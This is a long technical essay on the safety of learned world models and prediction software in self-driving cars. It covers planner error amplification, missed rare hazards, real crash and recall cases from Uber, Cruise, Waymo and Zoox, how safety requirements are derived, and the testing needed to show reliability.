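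Suppose that a planner compares 100 equally good candidate actions, and that the model's score for each contains an independent, normally distributed error. The scores are about right on average, but the planner chooses the highest, which lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the truth. If every plan would actually clear a cyclist by one metre, and the standard deviation of the error is 0.4 m, the chosen plan appears to clear the cyclist by about two metres. Searching more candidates increases the exaggeration, from about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 candidates to 3.9 with 10,000.

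In that example every plan was equally good, so the planner only misjudged its margin. The danger is greater when the model predicts the results of some actions more accurately than others. Suppose 90 of the 100 plans are familiar manoeuvres whose prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The other ten are unfamiliar, such as squeezing through a gap that no driver in the training data attempted, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1 m. The planner will pick one of the ten unfamiliar plans more than 99% of the time, although they are no better than the rest. If some of them are dangerous, a large optimistic error can still make a dangerous one look best.

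Prediction errors usually harm real planners less than this arithmetic suggests. Similar plans tend to share an error, which shifts their scores together and leaves their ranking unchanged. And when one plan is much better than the others, modest errors don't stop it from scoring highest. The problem is most serious where the planner has many options and the training data covers few of them. Wang and colleagues discuss several experiments of this kind, in which a policy learns entirely from recordings of someone else's choices and can then drift towards actions that never appear in the recordings.

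Ordinary accuracy tests can easily miss the errors that lead to accidents, because they average over all predictions, while the planner acts on the few it chose because they forecast good outcomes. In 2020 Nathan Lambert and colleagues found that a model's one-step accuracy did not reliably track the performance of a controller using it. Designers can subtract a penalty from the score of any plan whose forecast is uncertain, which helps to the extent that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

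### Missing hazards and missing futures

A planner cannot avoid a hazard that the internal state does not contain. The state may lack it because the sensors never distinguished a safe scene from a dangerous one, because the encoder compressed the difference away, or because the memory is out of date. As with MuZero, an encoder trained only for reward may drop a hazard. For example, a delivery robot could predict its journey time very well without recording whether the figure beside the shelves is a person or a trolley. The state can also keep information for too long. If the trolley has moved since the robot last observed it, even an accurate dynamics model will start its prediction from the wrong position.

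A planner that looks at only a sample of rollouts can miss a dangerous future, even if the model is perfect and its state is complete. If a pedestrian will step into the road in one future out of 20, ten random rollouts will miss that event 60% of the time. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the planner needs about 3,000 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. NIO's model can reportedly simulate 216 scenarios. If these were random samples for a single action, which NIO has not said they are, they would miss the one-in-a-thousand event about 80% of the time. Developers can search deliberately for dangerous futures instead of sampling at random, but the search can only find futures that the model can produce. A model trained on data with no examples of a dangerous event may give that event a probability of practically zero.

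A planner can also predict a possible collision correctly and still choose the dangerous action, because it averages over outcomes. Suppose that going carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision with a cost of 100 units, while waiting has a cost of 0.2 units. The expected cost of going is 0.1, which is lower than the cost of waiting, so the planner goes. The forecast was correct, and the fault lies in the costs or in the decision to use an average at all. Wang and colleagues distinguish between a limit on expected cost, a limit on the probability of an event, and a rule that applies to every journey. A planner can satisfy the first and still permit a few very bad outcomes.

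### Scenes that could not happen

Learned generators also produce unrealistic futures, and Zeng and colleagues collected examples in 2024. TrafficGen, which generates traffic as seen from above, placed several vehicles off the road and gave them paths that stayed off it. Another generator showed a vehicle flagrantly breaking traffic rules. DriveDreamer, the system that made parked vehicles disappear, also generated a plausible-looking but meaningless road marking.

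The same researchers put two cars in a simulator, each controlled by its own copy of MILE, a driving system built around a world model. One car tried to merge into the path of the other at a T-junction, and they collided after 3.2 seconds. The researchers had searched for starting positions likely to cause trouble, so the crash is weak evidence of how often MILE fails. Zeng and colleagues attribute such crashes to misread intentions in rare situations, but the crash doesn't establish that the prediction was at fault, because a planner that ignored a correct forecast could have caused the same collision.

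Baraldi and colleagues measured these defects more systematically in 2025. They had six video generators produce driving or robot scenes, which two AI models scored from 1 to 4, where 4 means realistic. Every generator averaged below 3. Nearly all scored lowest on consistency over time, where scores ran from 1.8 to 2.2, compared with 2.3 to 3.0 for obeying physics. In one clip a blue car emerged from the back of a truck, and in another the traffic lights floated in the air. Baraldi and colleagues consider human judges more reliable than the AI scorers, and newer generators may well do better. They also note that a popular quality measure, the Fréchet video distance, depends more on the quality of individual frames than on realistic motion, so a developer could improve that score without stopping cars from vanishing.

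The harm an impossible scene can do depends on how the system uses it. A truck that turns purple probably changes no decision, but if a car vanishes from a rollout, the planner may steer into the empty space. A policy trained on rollouts with vanishing cars can learn that blocked lanes tend to clear on their own.

### Correct but late

A forecast projects forward from sensor readings, and the vehicle loses some of the distance it has left to stop between those readings and the moment the brakes respond. A late forecast can therefore lead to a collision even if it is perfect in every other way. A car at 60 km/h that brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops in about 28 m, so it can just avoid a pedestrian 30 m ahead. If the computer takes an extra 0.3 seconds to finish the forecast, the car travels 5 m further before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 19 km/h.

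Delay can corrupt the forecast as well. If the camera image is fresh and the radar reading is a fifth of a second old, the combined data describes a scene that never existed, even though each sensor worked properly. Backups can also fail because of delay. A monitor may correctly detect that the prediction is wrong, but too late for the car's emergency manoeuvre to work.

### The chain from deviation to harm

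Wang and colleagues connect these mechanisms in a chain:

r → Δz → Δp → ΔJ → Δrank → Δa → H → ΔD.

Here r is a source of risk, such as a gap in the training data, and each Δ is a departure from what a sound system would have computed or done. The error begins in the internal state z and passes to the predicted futures p, then to the estimated safety cost J of each plan. This error can change how the plans rank, and so which action a the system takes. H is the harm, and D is the data the system collects afterwards. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. The robot's internal state loses the obstacle's position, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it. A delay in execution then leaves too little time to stop.

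Many accidents would involve only part of the chain. If the designers forgot to penalise driving through roadworks, the failure begins at J, though the state and the forecast may both be accurate. If the actuator responds late, the failure begins at a. Wang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest link that went wrong and treat everything later as propagation. This is useful because a collision looks much the same whichever link failed, but the repair depends on the link. To apply the method, investigators need records of what the sensors delivered, what state the system inferred, which futures it predicted for which plans, which plan it chose and what the machine then did. Wang and colleagues present their own sequences as possibilities, not as reconstructions of accidents.

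The last link, ΔD, lets an error persist after the event. Suppose a planner proposes driving on, but a runtime guard overrides it and brakes, and no collision occurs. If the log pairs the planner's proposal with the outcome, it will wrongly show that the car drove on without a collision. A dynamics model retrained on such records will predict that driving on is safe. The log has to contain the action the car actually took, or the guard's intervention will make a later accident more likely.

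The middle of the chain also gives a test of which errors matter. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant relation among the candidate plans, for instance which plans are feasible, which is safest, or which one the planner selects. In symbols,

DCE(M, M′) = 1 if G(M, z, A) ≠ G(M′, z, A), and 0 otherwise,

where M is a reference model, M′ is the model under test, A is the set of candidate plans, and G lists the relations that a model implies for state z. By this test the misplaced lorry two lanes away scores 0, and the thirty centimetres in the cyclist's path may score 1.

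The test is hard to apply in practice because it needs a reference model, and nobody has the true one outside a simulator. Wang and colleagues also include the smallest predicted safety margin among the relations. Because this margin is a continuous number, almost any difference between two models would change it slightly and score 1, so engineers would have to decide how large a change counts. The result also depends on the planner, so an error that is harmless today can become decision-critical after somebody rewrites the planning software.

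### When the forecast was wrong on a real road

Public records of automated-driving accidents come mainly from two American agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes in depth. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and receives a defect report whenever a company recalls its vehicles. For driving software, a recall usually means an update. The companies write these reports and often explain the cause in a sentence or two. No filing on the incidents below attributes the incident to a generative world model. Where the filings mention prediction, the term refers to software that forecasts how other road users will move.

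The best-documented case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 as she walked a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and "other". It typically predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane and that an "other" object would stay still. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown her moving steadily across the road. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, no forecast put her in the car's path. The designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

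The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and a one-second delay that Uber had added to suppress false alarms then held back the braking. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency brake during automated driving. The car struck Herzberg at about 63 km/h. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Afterwards Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay and left the Volvo's emergency brake active. The crash involved at least three of the mechanisms described above: the state lost information, the predictions did not include the dangerous future, and the response came late.

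The Cruise crash of March 2023 is about as clear a case of a wrong prediction as the filings contain. An articulated bus pulled out ahead of a driverless taxi in San Francisco. The taxi's sensors detected both sections of the bus before the rear section hid the front one. According to Cruise, the software predicted that the rear would follow the path it expected of the front, and it reacted to that prediction instead of to the rear section, which was slowing down directly ahead. The taxi braked too late and hit the bus at about 16 km/h, without injuring anyone. The rear of the bus was in plain view, so a simple check on the distance to the nearest surface could have prompted earlier braking. Cruise updated its fleet within days and filed a recall for 300 vehicles in April.

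A far worse Cruise accident, in October 2023, had a different cause. Another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which braked hard but ran over her. The software then got the state wrong, registering a collision from the side, and pulled over to get out of traffic. Pulling over is normally a safe response, but here it dragged her about six metres and injured her further. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software that decides what to do after a crash.

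Waymo's recall of February 2024 followed two collisions with the same pickup truck. In Phoenix in December 2023, a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out across two lanes. Waymo reported that its software mispredicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. One driverless Waymo car hit the pickup, the tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo car hit the pickup a few minutes later. Nobody was hurt. Waymo updated its 444 cars between December and January. Two human drivers might also have misjudged the pickup's movement, but their mistakes would have been independent, whereas two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake. A fleet of thousands has many chances to repeat it.

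In May 2025 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled the software in 270 vehicles after a collision in Las Vegas in April. A car was slowly approaching the road at right angles to an empty robotaxi. The robotaxi's software predicted that the car would pull out, so the robotaxi slowed and steered to the right. The car stopped instead, and the robotaxi braked hard but still hit it. Zoox paused its driverless operations and changed the software to predict this situation better. The prediction was cautious in that it assumed the other driver would not give way. But whether an assumption is cautious depends on how the vehicle responds to it, and here the robotaxi steered towards the place where the car stopped. Later that month Zoox issued a second recall for a different problem, after a robotaxi in San Francisco collided with an e-scooter and then started moving again while the rider lay beside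 it. Zoox improved the software's tracking of people close to the vehicle.

### When recognition or priorities were to blame

Waymo's trouble with motorway roadworks in 2026 has affected far more journeys, and the official explanation hardly involves prediction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote and submitted, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix in April. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said that its software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The first is an error in the system's estimate of the current state, and the second is an error in how the planner weighed its options. A mistaken forecast of one of those other hazards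 might have contributed, but Waymo does not mention one in the filing and left the form's field for the cause blank.

In the version of the report that NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised only unspecified software improvements and new operating procedures. The version of 2 July says that the update improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority over other hazards. The update also made the car slow down when it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone, which is sensible because it reduces the harm if the car misjudges the situation. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone. It resumed motorway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June all the affected cars in the recalled population of 3,871 had the new software.

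The repair did not prevent further incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. A day later, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes how California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, and how Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles and keeps them off freeways while Waymo works on a permanent remedy.

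Waymo says that none of the closed-lane events in the new recall caused a collision or an injury, and that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Both statements can be true of a system that keeps making one particular mistake. There were at least 13 incidents before the June update and 11 in the autumn, so the update did not eliminate the fault. These counts do not show whether the mistake became rarer, because the filings do not give the distance driven on freeways.

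Other Waymo recalls suggest that failures can occur in the later steps between prediction and accident. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that on faster roads a car may detect a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross, but only slow down instead of stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. This failure is hard to attribute to the rarity of the scene, since school buses are on the road every school day. NHTSA is now investigating whether the software update for this problem worked, because most of the violations came after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

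The second November recall is harder to classify because the public account fits more than one explanation. A Waymo car followed a police officer's directions at a junction, something then temporarily blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. The car may have lost the instruction from its internal state when it lost sight of the officer, or it may have kept the instruction but given it too little weight. Waymo completed an update on 6 November that is meant to improve how its cars respond to hand signals.

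Claims Journal also reports that NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica. The NTSB investigation could produce a second-by-second record of the car's forecasts and actions, like the one that exists for the Tempe crash. No recall filing has yet provided such a record.

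## What should be required of a predictive component?

Developers usually report a predictor's quality as an average, such as the mean distance between predicted and actual paths. A safety requirement has to start from the harm the system must avoid and work back to the prediction errors that could cause it. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* gives the example of stop signs. It is easy to require that a car identify every stop sign in time to stop comfortably, but much harder to say what this implies for the training data or the accuracy of a learned model.

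The left turn past a parked van is simple enough to work through in full. All the numbers are illustrative, and a real project would have to measure or justify each one.

### From a hazard to a miss rate

The hazard is that the car approaches the crossing too fast to stop while someone behind the van is about to step into its path. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h, which is fast for a turn), starts braking 0.5 s after the camera captures an image, and then slows at 6 m/s². It covers 5 m before the brakes act and 10²/(2 × 6) ≈ 8.3 m while braking, so it needs 13.3 m and 0.5 + 10/6 ≈ 2.2 s to stop.

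The forecast therefore has to reach at least 2.2 s ahead. A shorter rollout for braking would end with the car still moving, so it would not show whether the car stops before the crossing. If the car drives on instead, it needs about the same time, because a 4.5 m car that starts 13.3 m away takes 2.2 s to clear a crossing 4 m wide. Somebody walking at 1.4 m/s covers 3 m in that time, so the predictor has to allow for anyone who might be hidden within 3 m of the car's path. For a child running at 3 m/s, the distance is 6.5 m.

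Next comes the permitted error rate. Suppose the target is at most 10⁻⁸ harmful events per hour of driving, the car makes 20 of these turns an hour, and a hidden pedestrian steps into its path in one turn in 1,000. An independent runtime guard catches 99% of the cases that the predictor misses. If m is the share of these pedestrians that the predictor misses, then

20 × (1/1,000) × m × (1/100) ≤ 10⁻⁸,

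which gives m ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁵. The predictor may miss at most 5 in 100,000.

This limit is strict because it counts every miss that gets past the guard as a harmful event, although some pedestrians would jump back. But it is also lenient, because it allots the whole target to a single hazard. If ten equally frequent hazards had to share the target, the limit would be 5 in a million. Without the guard, the limit would be 5 in 10 million, and a guard that tends to miss the same pedestrians as the predictor provides much less protection than its 99% suggests.

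Average accuracy would hide all of this. A predictor that always predicted an empty crossing would be right in 99.9% of turns. One that missed one in twenty hidden pedestrians and made no other mistakes would be right in 99.995% of turns, but would still exceed the target by a factor of 1,000.

A forecast is usually a probability, since the car cannot know whether anyone is behind the van. A "miss" here means that the forecast gave a low enough probability of somebody stepping out that the planner took the turn at speed, and somebody then stepped out. The limit therefore applies to the planner as well. Over all the turns that the car takes at speed, the average chance that somebody steps out must be no more than about 5 in 100 million. A planner that takes the turn at speed whenever the predicted chance is below 1% could break the target even with perfect forecasts. In practice, a target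 this strict probably means that the car has to slow down whenever something hides the area from which a person could reach its path, a rule that an inspector could check without knowing anything about neural networks.

### A derivation for a lane detector

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) at the University of York give a longer derivation for a car that keeps itself centred in a motorway lane. They assume the car is 1.8 m wide and travels at 31 m/s in lanes 3.7 m wide. They also start from a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour, in their case for leaving the safe part of the road, and allocate a little under half of it to perception. They conclude that the car's estimate of its sideways position may be wrong by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 camera frames in a row. When the detector finds no lane markings, the system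 may extrapolate from earlier ones for at most 0.94 s.

From these limits they derive figures that a machine learning team can test. The learned detector needs a recall (the share of real markings it finds) above 0.910 and a precision (the share of reported markings that are real) above 0.995. The recall figure is lower than the 99.995% in the left turn because it applies to single frames. If the detector misses a marking in one frame, the lane tracker fills the gap, so only a long run of errors is dangerous. In the left turn, a single bad forecast can commit the car to the turn.

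The last steps of the derivation are less convincing. Shahbeigi and colleagues account for errors tending to persist from frame to frame, and calculate that the detector may be wrong in at most 2.7% of frames, an accuracy of 97.3%. They then lower the required accuracy to 88.9% because of other protections and test results, but don't show the calculation. The recall and precision limits are still based on the 2.7% figure. They also limit the mean squared position error to 0.66 m, although a squared error should be in square metres. An outsider can spot these problems only because Shahbeigi and colleagues published each link from the hazard to the final number. That is a good reason to require everyone to publish such links.

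They also propose a template. A conventional requirement might state that the detector shall output the lane positions whenever markings are visible, which leaves out how often it may fail and for how long. Their template adds the context, the metric, the limit, the number of inputs, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence. In roughly that form, the left-turn requirement could read:

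> This requirement applies to left turns in daylight at up to 10 m/s, when an object hides part of the crossing and a person is about to step into the car's path. The forecast available when the car is 13.3 m from the person's path shall give the person stepping out a high enough probability to make the planner slow down. The forecast shall fail to do this in at most 5 in 100,000 encounters, with 95% confidence.

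Showing through testing that a predictor meets such a figure is a separate and much harder task. The British standards body BSI (2025) has published a worked example of refining safety requirements in a similar way for a learned object detector in a car.

### What to measure

A forecast needs more than a low miss rate to be fit for use. The table lists seven measurable requirements.

| Requirement | Measurable form | Illustrative value for the left turn |
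|---|---|---|
| Recall of hazards | Share of real hazards that the forecast included in time for the car to stop | 99.995% of hidden pedestrians who step out |
| Error at the horizon that matters | A high percentile of the position error at the time on which the decision depends | For pedestrians in view, under 0.7 m at 2.2 s in 99.9% of cases |
| Calibration on hazardous cases | Match between predicted and observed frequencies, computed on hazardous cases alone | Of the turns past a van with a predicted chance of 20%, somebody steps out in about 20% |
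| Response to a changed action | Share of staged tests in which the model ranks the actions in the same order as the real outcomes | Waiting, creeping and turning, ranked by clearance |
| Latency | Longest time from sensor reading to forecast under full computing load | 0.2 s out of the total of 0.5 s |
| Signal that the model is outside its domain | Share of out-of-domain cases that it flags in time to act, and its rate of false alarms | A warning at least 13.3 m before the crossing |
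| Traceability | Share of limits with a recorded link to a hazard, an assumption and a test | All of them, including the rate of one pedestrian in 1,000 turns |

High recall alone is easy to achieve, because a model that forecasts a pedestrian at every crossing never misses one. A car using this model would creep through every turn, so the developer also has to report how often the car slows down unnecessarily. The 0.7 m limit on position error assumes that the planner leaves a gap of 1 m and that the car may stray 0.3 m from its planned path. Mean error would be the wrong measure, because an average of 0.3 m is compatible with an occasional error of 3 m.

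The calibration requirement specifies hazardous cases because a model can be calibrated on average and still be badly wrong in those cases. Suppose a van hides the crossing in one turn in 200, somebody steps out in a fifth of those turns, and nobody steps out in any other turn. Somebody then steps out in one turn in 1,000 overall. A model that forecasts a 0.1% chance at every turn is perfectly calibrated on average, but when the van is there, the true chance is 20%, 200 times the forecast. Wang and colleagues add that average calibration does not show that a model is calibrated on the plans the planner selects, which tend to be the ones with optimistic errors.

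The response to a changed action is easy to overlook because recordings contain only the action the driver took. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) describes a test of this with world models that simulate traffic. In a significant number of scenarios, models at the top of a public ranking did well when they controlled all the road users but failed when some road users replayed recorded movements. A planner needs the accuracy these models lacked, because it constantly has to predict what other people will do if its own car departs from the usual path.

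The developer should count a correct forecast as a miss if it arrives too late for the car to stop, and include it in the 5 misses allowed per 100,000. Wang and colleagues warn that an out-of-domain monitor may react to unusual scenery but still report high confidence in a badly modelled braking distance. Such a monitor would flag a purple lorry but not an icy road.

### Why likelihood and realism are poor substitutes

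Many predictors learn by maximising likelihood, the probability that the model gives to what happened in the recordings. Likelihood gives little weight to a rare hazard, as the van example shows. A model that correctly forecasts 20% when a van hides the crossing and practically zero otherwise gains only about 0.005 per turn in average log-likelihood over the model that forecasts 0.1% at every turn. Forecasting one coordinate of one oncoming car's position with 1% less error could gain almost twice as much. A developer choosing between these two improvements by likelihood would choose the more accurate position forecast, and the car would keep driving past vans at speed.

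The first improvement is better when judged by decision-critical error, which counts only errors that change how the plans compare. Replacing 0.1% with 20% changes the plan from turning to creeping, while a 1% improvement in the oncoming car's predicted position will rarely change it. Wang and colleagues suggest three ways to look for such errors. Testers can alter or remove parts of the internal state and see whether the decision changes, vary the length of the rollout and its uncertainty, and check whether the planner favours plans for which the model is known to be unreliable.

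Visual realism is an even worse guide. The evidence of a person behind a van may be a pair of shoes under the bumper, which fill a tiny part of the image. A video model can leave out the shoes and still render the brickwork realistically. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which predictable but irrelevant backgrounds took up a visual world model's capacity or disrupted its performance. Those experiments measured task success, so they show that the background can displace information a controller needs, but not how often it displaces information about a hazard.

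*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to three mismatches between what models learn and what safety requires. One, the likelihood-risk mismatch, is that the futures that matter most for a decision are often not the most common ones. The paper also argues that multiplying probability by severity does not solve this, because two futures with the same score may call for different responses. For example, a likely scrape and an unlikely fatal collision can have the same score, even though only one may leave room to recover.

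The prediction-intervention mismatch arises because the car's own actions affect what happens next. If the car creeps forward at the junction, it gets a better view past the van, and oncoming drivers may slow down or sound their horns. A model that has learned what usually follows a scene may not correctly predict what would follow an action that nobody took. The horizon-accumulation mismatch concerns decisions that are each acceptable but unsafe in combination. A slightly pushy merge may cause no collision but still set off a wave of braking behind it. A car that waits too often may block the junction, and the drivers behind it may start to behave unpredictably. Ma and colleagues point out that a longer rollout does not fix this, because the system also has to keep track of what it did earlier and how others reacted.

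### Risk-informed world models

Ma and colleagues propose a "risk-informed world model" as a remedy. It has to predict what follows from each action, including whether the system could still recover. Its training and later updates have to depend on what matters for decisions. And it has to pass its uncertainty, and any assumptions it cannot support, to whatever separate mechanism checks the action. One way to train it would be to minimise a combined loss,

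L = L_dyn + λᵥL_value + λᵣL_risk + λₘL_rec,

where the terms measure errors in the predicted dynamics, in the value of each situation, in the safety margin and in the margin for recovery. The weights λ set how much each one counts. With only the first term, the model has little reason to retain the shoes under the van. The third and fourth terms give it one, provided that the training data contains cases in which the shoes mattered. Developers can oversample such cases, as XPeng does with moments of hard braking, but then they have to recalibrate the probabilities, or the model will expect pedestrians far too often.

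They also describe a test that an assessor could run on an existing system. The assessor removes one possible future from the forecast, keeps everything else fixed, and checks whether the planner changes how it ranks the actions or which ones it classes as acceptable or needing more evidence. If it does, that future is consequential. The assessor has to state where the removed probability goes. If the 20% for "somebody steps out" moves to "nobody is there", the planner will turn. If it moves to "somebody waits at the kerb", the planner may still wait. Two of their proposed measures follow from this idea. Critical-branch recall would measure how many of the consequential futures the model includes, and decision-change recall would measure how many of the necessary changes of action it brings about.

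At the junction, the resulting system could turn, adjust its timing, creep forward to see more, wait, or give up the turn. Much of this already exists in separate planners and safety filters, and Ma and colleagues present their proposal as a research direction, with no experiment to show that it makes a car safer. They want the model to keep only credible futures, so that it does not stop for every imaginable danger. This depends on somebody deciding what counts as credible, and people would disagree about futures like the hidden pedestrian. Ma and colleagues do state that better calibration cannot recover a hazard that the model never represented.

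### York's structural causal world models

Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026), another group at York, take the safety engineer's perspective in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*. They propose a formal model of the conditions under which a system can operate safely. The model covers the environment, the context and the system's own state, and combines logical constraints, probabilities and causal links in a form that people can read and software can check.

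In a structural causal model, each quantity is a function of its direct causes and some randomness. To find out what an intervention would do, the engineer sets one quantity to a chosen value and leaves the other equations alone. For the left turn, a very small model of this kind might have two equations and a constraint:

D = f(V, noise), S = 0.5v + v²/12, S < D.

Here V is the visibility, D is the distance at which the car can detect a person, v is its speed and S is its stopping distance. If fog reduces D to 8 m, a car at 10 m/s breaks the constraint, because it needs 13.3 m to stop. With this model, an engineer can trace the hazard to the fog and work out a new speed limit of about 7.2 m/s.

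A learned predictor may not show how a change in conditions affects safety. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, uses visibility as an example. A predictor may learn that poor visibility is associated with a higher risk of collision, but a safety engineer needs to know how safety changes when visibility itself deteriorates. If human drivers slow down in fog, the recordings may show few collisions in fog, and the predictor could wrongly learn that fog is fairly harmless at any speed.

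The York model and a learned predictor therefore do different jobs. The predictor uses data to estimate, many times a second, what will happen next. The York model sets out the conditions that a safety claim depends on, and engineers can use it to analyse hazards, pass requirements down to components and monitor the system in operation. It is hardly a world model in the sense used for cars and robots. Zou regards the two as complementary and sees a further use for explicit models, because at present the planner, the simulator, the runtime monitor and the safety case may each rest on a different idea of acceptable risk or the limits of the operating domain.

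Zou and colleagues illustrate the method with examples from automated driving, in which they analyse hazards and derive safety requirements. Such examples can show that the method produces traceable requirements, but not that the requirements are the right ones. Engineers have to supply the causal links, and if they forget that spray from a lorry can obscure the camera's view, their model will permit too high a speed without flagging any uncertainty.

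### Can anyone specify this completely?

One objection is that open roads contain more situations than anybody can list. Two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit a pickup that was being towed backwards at an angle, which hardly anyone would have thought to list. Burton concedes that, except in trivial applications, nobody can specify the correct output for every input. Nobody can know exactly how often each input occurs on the road either, so every measured failure rate is an approximation.

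His answer is to specify constraints instead of outputs. A safety contract states that whenever an input i satisfies certain assumptions A, the output of the learned system M satisfies certain guarantees G:

for all i, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

Nobody can prove that a predictive component will meet its guarantees for every input that satisfies its assumptions, so the practical requirement is that it meet them with at least a stated probability when the assumptions hold. Such a guarantee can cover situations that the engineers did not foresee. For example, a guarantee that the vehicle can always stop within the space that is visibly clear applies to a pickup being towed backwards, a sofa in the road and an escaped horse.

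The list of harms is also much shorter than the list of situations. In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Skoglund and colleagues propose setting a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, from minor damage to death, and then assigning types of incident to those classes. Every collision with a pedestrian falls under one of the limits, whatever led up to it, so engineers can argue that the top-level goals are complete.

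The requirements on a component lack that completeness. A limit on collisions with pedestrians covers every such collision, but the requirement on hidden pedestrians at crossings covers only one way a collision can happen, and there may be others that nobody has identified. To deal with this, Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the operating domain into partial domains, such as a motorway in sunshine. They write requirements for one, then add rain and other conditions until the parts cover the whole domain. They also record the conditions they judge irrelevant, so that somebody can challenge the judgement later. If validation reveals a reproducible failure, the earlier assumptions no longer hold and the team has to repeat the safety process.

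Engineers can also reserve part of the target for causes that nobody has thought of. If they reserve half of the 10⁻⁸, the limit for hidden pedestrians falls from 5 to 2.5 in 100,000. The size of the reserve is a guess, but leaving it out assumes that there are no unknown causes, which is surely wrong.

The objection is correct about situations, so no one can claim that a list of requirements is complete. But it is a weaker reason not to write one, because several of the failures on public roads involved things any competent list would include, such as roadworks, school buses and people crossing away from a crosswalk.

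## How much testing would show that a learned predictor is reliable enough?

A limit such as 5 misses in 100,000 encounters is a claim about reliability, which is the probability of failure under a stated pattern of use. Software that always gives the same output for the same input can still fail at random because its inputs arrive at random, as Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), note that "the reliability of a program" really means its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. A pedestrian predictor's reliability could differ as much between a quiet suburb and a street with a school.

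### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and that what happens in one hour has no bearing on the next. The probability that it runs for n hours without a failure is then e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when

λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n failure-free hours, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The "95%" means that if the true rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing n failure-free hours would have been less than 5%. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of meeting its target.

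For the target of 10⁻⁸ harmful events an hour used in the left-turn example, the rule requires 300 million failure-free hours. A thousand vehicles running day and night cover 8.76 million hours a year, so they would need 34 years. If one failure occurs, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.7 and the test takes 54 years.

The requirement on the predictor alone takes much less driving to test. To show that it misses at most 5 in 100,000 hidden pedestrians, testers need 60,000 encounters without a miss. With one encounter in 1,000 turns and 20 turns an hour, an encounter happens every 50 hours, so the test takes 3 million hours of driving, or four months for the thousand vehicles. But the predictor's limit is this lenient only because a runtime guard is supposed to catch 99% of its misses, and somebody has to show that too. To show directly that the predictor and the guard both fail in at most 5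 in 10 million encounters, testers need 6 million encounters without a joint failure, which again takes 300 million hours.

Littlewood and Strigini describe the same circular problem for systems that run several independently written versions of a program. Experiments had shown that such versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. If engineers try to measure this dependence by observing the complete system, they face the original testing problem again.

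### The classic limits

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a flight system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. If one copy were tested, the first failure would take over a million years on average to appear. With ten thousand copies tested at once, it would take 114 years.

Testing would still take too long even if every fault it revealed were repaired. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs, and extrapolated the trend. They found that 23 bugs would have to be removed to meet the flight requirement, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000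 years of execution.

Littlewood and Strigini also argued that an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free observation. To reach the same confidence from a shorter test, the observer must start with strong beliefs about the system, and these need some scientific basis.

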